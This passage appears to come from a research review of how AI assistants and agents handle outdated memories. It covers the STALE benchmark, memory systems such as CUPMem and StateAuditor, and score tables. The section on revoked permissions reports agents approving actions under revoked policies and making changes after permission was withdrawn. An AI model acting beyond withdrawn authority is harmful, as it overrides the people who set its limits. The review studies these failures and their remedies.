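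| Model | Same attribute: direct | Same attribute: premise | Same attribute: open | Propagated: direct | Propagated: premise | Propagated: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 | 1.5 | 42 | 25 | 1.5 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 |

All the questions concern the same scenarios, so the totals give a minimum for how often a model's answers disagree. On same-attribute conflicts, Qwen3.5-27B recognised the change in 76% of scenarios but gave suitable open advice in only 39%. In at least 37% of scenarios, it recognised the change when asked but failed to account for it in its open advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same in at least 21%.

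A language model graded the answers, and its errors exaggerate this gap. Chao and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones on 240 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The verdicts matched on 95.8%, but on open requests the grader rejected 7 of the 42 answers that people accepted. If it wrongly rejected the same share of Gemini's acceptable open advice about same-attribute conflicts, the true score is about 85% rather than 71%, which removes most of the gap. The same correction raises Qwen3.5-27B only from 39% to 47%, still far below 76%. The grader also had to fail advice that was too vague, so a failed open request doesn't always mean that the model relied on the old fact.

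Direct questions were not always easier than open requests. On propagated conflicts, GPT-5.4 gave suitable advice in response to open requests almost twice as often as it recognised the change when asked directly. This may be because a direct question mentions the old fact, which draws the model's attention to the conversation about it.

Models probably score very low on outdated premises partly because they rely on outdated memory and partly because they defer to the user. The user makes the request after breaking a leg and says in it that they cycle every day, which is recent evidence for the old belief. A helpful assistant would still mention the leg before suggesting a route. But a model that accepts the premise may be deferring to the user, as models did when users suggested wrong answers to factual questions.

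### Evidence that is retrieved but does not replace the old fact

Chao and colleagues also tested five existing memory systems, which search stored notes instead of rereading every conversation, and examined the best one, LightMem, in detail. All five used GPT-4o-mini to write answers. The 20 notes LightMem retrieved included the new evidence for 77.5% of direct questions and 67.8% of open requests. Even when the notes included it, the answers were wrong for 56.1% of the direct questions and 78.6% of the open requests.

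Part of the cause was how LightMem stored new evidence. When a new note arrived, the system compared it with the three most similar existing notes. These included the outdated note in 60.5% of cases, but the system identified only 3.3% of those outdated notes as needing an update. It then kept both the old and new facts, without marking which was current.

In one scenario, a user moves from Seattle to Austin. When asked directly, the assistant said the user had moved. When a request assumed the user still lived in Seattle, the search ranked the Seattle note first and the best Austin note tenth, and the assistant gave advice about Seattle. For the open request, the search returned no Austin note, so the search step caused that failure.

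*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how much an outdated note lowers accuracy just by staying in the prompt. The benchmark uses 892 real facts that changed over time, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. Murshed compared a memory that discards old versions of a fact with one that keeps everything. Both put the same statement first for all 468 test questions, but answers based on the memory that kept everything were 29.5 percentage points less accurate with one answering model and 65.6 points less accurate with another. The prompts in this comparison showed no dates, so the models often had no way to tell which statement was current. A memory system can therefore pass a test of its search results even when the answering model has to guess.

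When the whole history is in the prompt, a failed search can't explain why a model uses an outdated fact. Chao and colleagues found that two Qwen3.5 models, while processing the later conversation, paid hardly more attention to the earlier one than to an unrelated conversation beside it. The models seem not to have reconciled the two facts when they read the new one. At question time, correct answers tended to go with more attention to the new conversation relative to the old one, especially in the middle layers. This fits the proposal from the coin experiments that a model makes a fresh estimate for each question. But the samples had at most 20 scenarios per group, and attention patterns alone don't show what caused an answer.

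### Settling conflicts when the assistant writes a note

If old and new notes cause trouble when they coexist, a memory system could settle the conflict as soon as the new evidence arrives. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that does this in four steps:

1. It extracts facts about the user from the new conversation and files each under a heading, such as "current health state" or "current commute mode".
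2. It looks for older notes that the new fact might affect, including notes under other headings. A leg injury belongs under health, but the search extends to transport.
3. A language model decides whether each of those older notes still holds, is outdated, has a replacement, or has become unsafe to rely on although nobody knows what replaced it.
4. When a question arrives, the system treats only the notes that still hold as current and passes on outdated ones as history.

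The last option in the third step fits the cyclist's case, because the broken leg rules out cycling to work but doesn't show how the user gets there now. CUPMem also keeps outdated notes, so it can still answer questions about the past.

The table compares it with LightMem and with GPT-4o-mini when the history is in the prompt. All three use the same answering model.

| Memory | Same attribute: direct | Same attribute: premise | Same attribute: open | Propagated: direct | Propagated: premise | Propagated: open | Overall |
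|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History in the prompt | 30 | 0 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 91 | 78 | 32 | 89 | 75 | 43 | 68.0 |

CUPMem answered nearly all the direct questions correctly and was much better at resisting outdated premises, but it still failed on most open requests for advice. This is probably because the first two kinds of question mention the old belief, so the system can look it up and find that it has expired. A request for the best way to the office doesn't mention the belief, so the system has to work out which notes matter.

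The weak answering model probably accounts for much of the remaining failure. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested CUPMem with the much larger Qwen3.5-122B on 60 propagated conflicts. The system answered 75% of open requests well, compared with about 82% of direct questions, so little of the gap between the two remained. However, *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of only 51.7% on STALE for a version of CUPMem rebuilt with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The method's success depends heavily on the model and implementation details.

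In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, CUPMem used about 2 million tokens per scenario, while their own method, TRACE, used about 500,000 and simpler methods used about 217,000. TRACE waits until an agent needs its old notes, then looks for later events that might undermine each note and checks each suspected conflict separately. On the 60 scenarios, TRACE scored 59% overall and CUPMem scored 81%.

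Xiong and colleagues also report results for newer models on a larger set of propagated conflicts. They recast each scenario so that an agent leaves a team, misses changes made by its four teammates, and returns. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model answered all three questions correctly.

| Model | Best of the simpler methods | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 18.0 | 39.0 |
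| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.6 | 42.9 |

The recast version is probably much easier than the original test, so these scores do not show that newer models have overcome the problem. In the original test, Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected only 14% of outdated premises on propagated conflicts, so it got all three answers right in at most 14% of scenarios. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash is unlikely to be four times as good. The three models still differ widely on the recast version, and two fail on most scenarios even with help.

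### Checking a draft against each changed fact

Another approach leaves the memory unchanged and checks the answer before the user sees it. Automatic fact-checkers usually extract the claims in a text and compare each with the evidence. Sun and He point out that this method misses many outdated assumptions because the text never states them. For example, a list of weekend outings near Seattle can assume that the user lives there without saying so.

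In tests, a checker of this kind, running on GPT-5.5, found the outdated assumption in 88% of draft answers to direct questions and in all draft answers to questions with an outdated premise, but in only 38% of draft answers to open requests. Adding worked examples or asking the checker to reason step by step lowered the rate for open requests to 13%.

Their system, StateAuditor, therefore also lists what has changed in the user's life and tests whether the draft fits each new fact. For every suspected change, a language model must quote one note for the old state and one for the new. Ordinary code then checks that each quotation comes from a single note and that the note about the new state is later. If the draft relies on the old state, another call to a model rewrites the draft. If the notes leave the matter unclear, the system adds a question for the user.

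In the main test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the drafts from a short selection of notes. The table gives the percentage of good answers, averaged over both types of conflict. The earlier version of StateAuditor already checked in both directions but did not have to support each change with a pair of dated quotations.

| System | Direct question | Outdated premise | Open request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
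| Draft without a check | 45.3 | 17.0 | 56.3 | 39.5 |
| Earlier version of StateAuditor | 73.5 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| Final version | 71.5 | 71.3 | 78.0 | 73.6 |

The final version scored 5.0 percentage points higher than the earlier one (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 7.2), mainly because it did better on open requests. To test whether extra evidence and computation explained the gain, Sun and He ran a control with the same evidence, number of model calls and rewriting step, but without the list of changes. It scored 69.2%, so nearly all of the gain came from identifying the changes explicitly. The checks in code did not improve accuracy: on 100 scenarios, the system scored 73.3% with them and 74.0% without, because the model rarely proposed a change that the code rejected. The checks may matter more with a weaker model.

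Checking drafts also led the full system to rewrite about 80% of answers in conversations where nothing had changed, mostly to add a question for the user. Between 56% and 94% of these questions were unnecessary, depending on which model judged them. Another version rewrites a draft only when it finds a clear change. It altered 3% of the answers in these conversations and still scored 72.3% on STALE, so it is the better choice for most assistants.

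The gain did not appear on every test. On a benchmark of changing preferences, StateAuditor raised the share of answers that fitted the user's current preference from 30.8% to 45.8%, but a control without the list of changes reached 41.7%. StateAuditor brought no gain on a harder set of 120 scenarios written by a Claude model.

### Model size and misleading dates

Larger models might be expected to resist outdated notes better. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested this with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They separate reliance, which is how often a model acts on the outdated value, from harm, which they define as

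Δ = accuracy with the stored note − accuracy without any note.

In half of the 300 scenarios, the model needed the stored note to complete the task, for example to book a flight on the user's usual airline. When the note was outdated, the models followed it 92% to 100% of the time. This is weak evidence about how models update, because the prompt contained no sign that the note was outdated, and a person with the same information would have followed it too.

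The other half tests a real conflict. A calendar entry in the prompt puts a meeting in Room B, but a stored note puts it in Room A. The table shows how often the models followed the note when it was plain and when the researchers made it look as current as possible, mainly by giving it a later date than the calendar entry. The last three columns show accuracy in a separate comparison of different ways to present a conflict.

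| Model size | Followed plain note | Followed note made to look current | Accuracy: both items unmarked | Accuracy: sources and dates added | Accuracy: old item removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 41% | 95% | 100% |

The 8-billion-parameter model always chose the right room without a stored note and never did with the misleading note, so Δ was −1, the largest harm possible. A date just one day later produced most of the effect. The 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models were also much more likely to follow an old note with a later date.

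Hu and Ramachandran describe this as excessive trust, but the larger models were also using the date correctly, since a note dated after the calendar entry is normally better evidence of where the meeting is. These later-dated notes were outdated only because the researchers had given them false dates. The result points to a risk in memory systems that put a new date on an old fact, for example when they rewrite or merge notes. The larger models did better than the small ones when sources and dates were labeled correctly, so the result does not show that larger models are worse at giving up old beliefs.

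The models treated a wrong note much like a wrong document. When Hu and Ramachandran presented the same item as a document instead of a memory, the three smaller models followed it more often, and the largest showed no significant difference. Reasoning in writing did not reduce the models' reliance on the item, but the researchers tested this only on tasks whose prompts lacked the correct answer, so reasoning could not have found it.

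Removing the old item worked best at every size, as in Murshed's results. To do that, a memory system must first recognise that two statements concern the same fact. In Murshed's tests, with a common method that compares sentences by similarity, the current fact ranked first for 85.9% of questions when every statement used a person's full name, and for 51.3% when later statements used shorter forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard".

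### Permissions that outlive their withdrawal

In STALE, an outdated belief leads to bad advice, which the user can ignore, but an agent that can approve payments or delete files may act on the belief directly. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested this with company policies. They gave five memory systems a revoked policy, such as a rule that one reviewer is enough to approve a software release, along with its replacement. They then asked an agent to decide a case using whatever the memory returned.

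On two of the systems, Graphiti and mem0, the search returned both policies and always ranked the revoked one first. Graphiti did so with its normal settings, but mem0 did so only after the researchers switched off a filter that is on by default. Agents built on nine models took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials on these systems. With GPT-5.5, the rate was 33.3%. When the search left out policies marked as revoked, no agent took the unsafe action.

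The database had recorded the revocation, but the search gave the agent only the text of the two policies, without the revocation mark or the dates. Telling the agent to disregard superseded policies lowered the rate of unsafe actions only to 37.2%, because nothing in the prompt showed which policy had been superseded. Whether the prompt itself prohibited the action made more difference. Agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials without a prohibition and 12.9% with one, although these groups also used different scenarios.

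The systems often failed even to record the revocation. When the researchers described the change in ordinary prose, as a user would, three of the five systems did not mark the old policy as revoked in any of the nine scenarios. Graphiti marked it as revoked in four scenarios and Zep in six.

An agent that would have respected a withdrawal of permission can fail in a similar way if the withdrawal comes just before it acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested this by withdrawing permission immediately before an agent's first change. Agents built on four different models made the change anyway, in all three runs per model. When a status check showed them a notice of the withdrawal, they made no unauthorised changes. The remedy is for software to recheck the permission at the moment of the action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that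 existing systems have ways to grant and check permissions but almost no ways to withdraw them or let them expire.

### Errors that spread through plans

A single outdated fact can support several later decisions. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who is free on Friday afternoon. The assistant concludes that a three o'clock review is possible and prepares to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. A memory system may correct the user's availability but leave the review in the plan, because the message about the flight doesn't mention the review.

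The StateGraph system records which conclusions depend on which facts. For each possible link, a language model judges whether the conclusion would still hold if the fact were no longer true and everything else stayed the same. When the fact later changes, the system retires the conclusion only if nothing else supports it. A version that retired everything connected to the changed fact wrongly discarded 25.0% of the items that should have stayed, compared with 5.2% for the full system.

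The table shows how well three systems identified the conclusions that a change had undermined. The score, F1, is 100 if a system finds all of them and retires nothing else.

| System | One step from the change | Two steps | Three or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 30.8 |
| CUPMem | 75.8 | 62.9 | 49.1 |
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 |

Some of this fall is expected, since one failed link breaks the chain, as with chained questions about edited facts. The results come from 50 cases that the researchers wrote themselves, with no more than 15 at each distance, and they did not record how many times they ran each test. They also left out their results on actions, so the experiment shows that outdated plans stayed in memory, but not that an agent carried them out. On STALE, StateGraph scored 52.0%, almost the same as CUPMem.

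### Risks that tests have not yet shown

An assistant could confirm that its user can no longer eat nuts and later order a meal that contains them. It could also state the new date of a deadline but leave its reminders and bookings arranged around the old one. Both failures are plausible extensions of STALE, whose topics include allergies and deadlines. But Chao and colleagues don't report results by topic, and the assistants they tested only wrote answers, so the benchmark doesn't show how often an agent would place the wrong order.

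*Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outdated memory could also disrupt an agent's use of tools. If a reporting service changes the format it accepts, an agent with no history might fail once and stop. An agent that has stored the old format and a routine built on it might instead try to repair the request, send invalid data and apply expired rules about how long to keep records. The paper is a proposal for a benchmark, and the researchers have not measured how often this happens.

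These studies cite records of real faults, but the records do not isolate outdated beliefs as a cause. Qian and colleagues cite an analysis of 998 bug reports from agent software, in which misused or incompatible interfaces accounted for 55% of the failures, but the analysis did not examine what the agents had stored about their users. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* collects 17 security advisories about software that allowed lasting changes beyond what an approval covered. Those faults are in how programs enforce approvals and could occur without a language model.

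The risk with the most direct support is that users check a correction only by asking about it. With CUPMem and GPT-4o-mini, the assistant answered the direct question correctly in 91% of same-attribute scenarios but gave suitable advice on open-ended requests in only 32%. So in at least 65% of the scenarios where the assistant passed the direct check, it would have failed the open-ended request, or about 58% after allowing for harsh grading. Asking again does not help if both answers draw on the same memory. A better check is to make an ordinary request that depends on the new fact without mentioning it, such as asking for a dinner recipe after reporting an allergy. Users should also inspect any orders, reminders or permissions that the assistant set up before the change.
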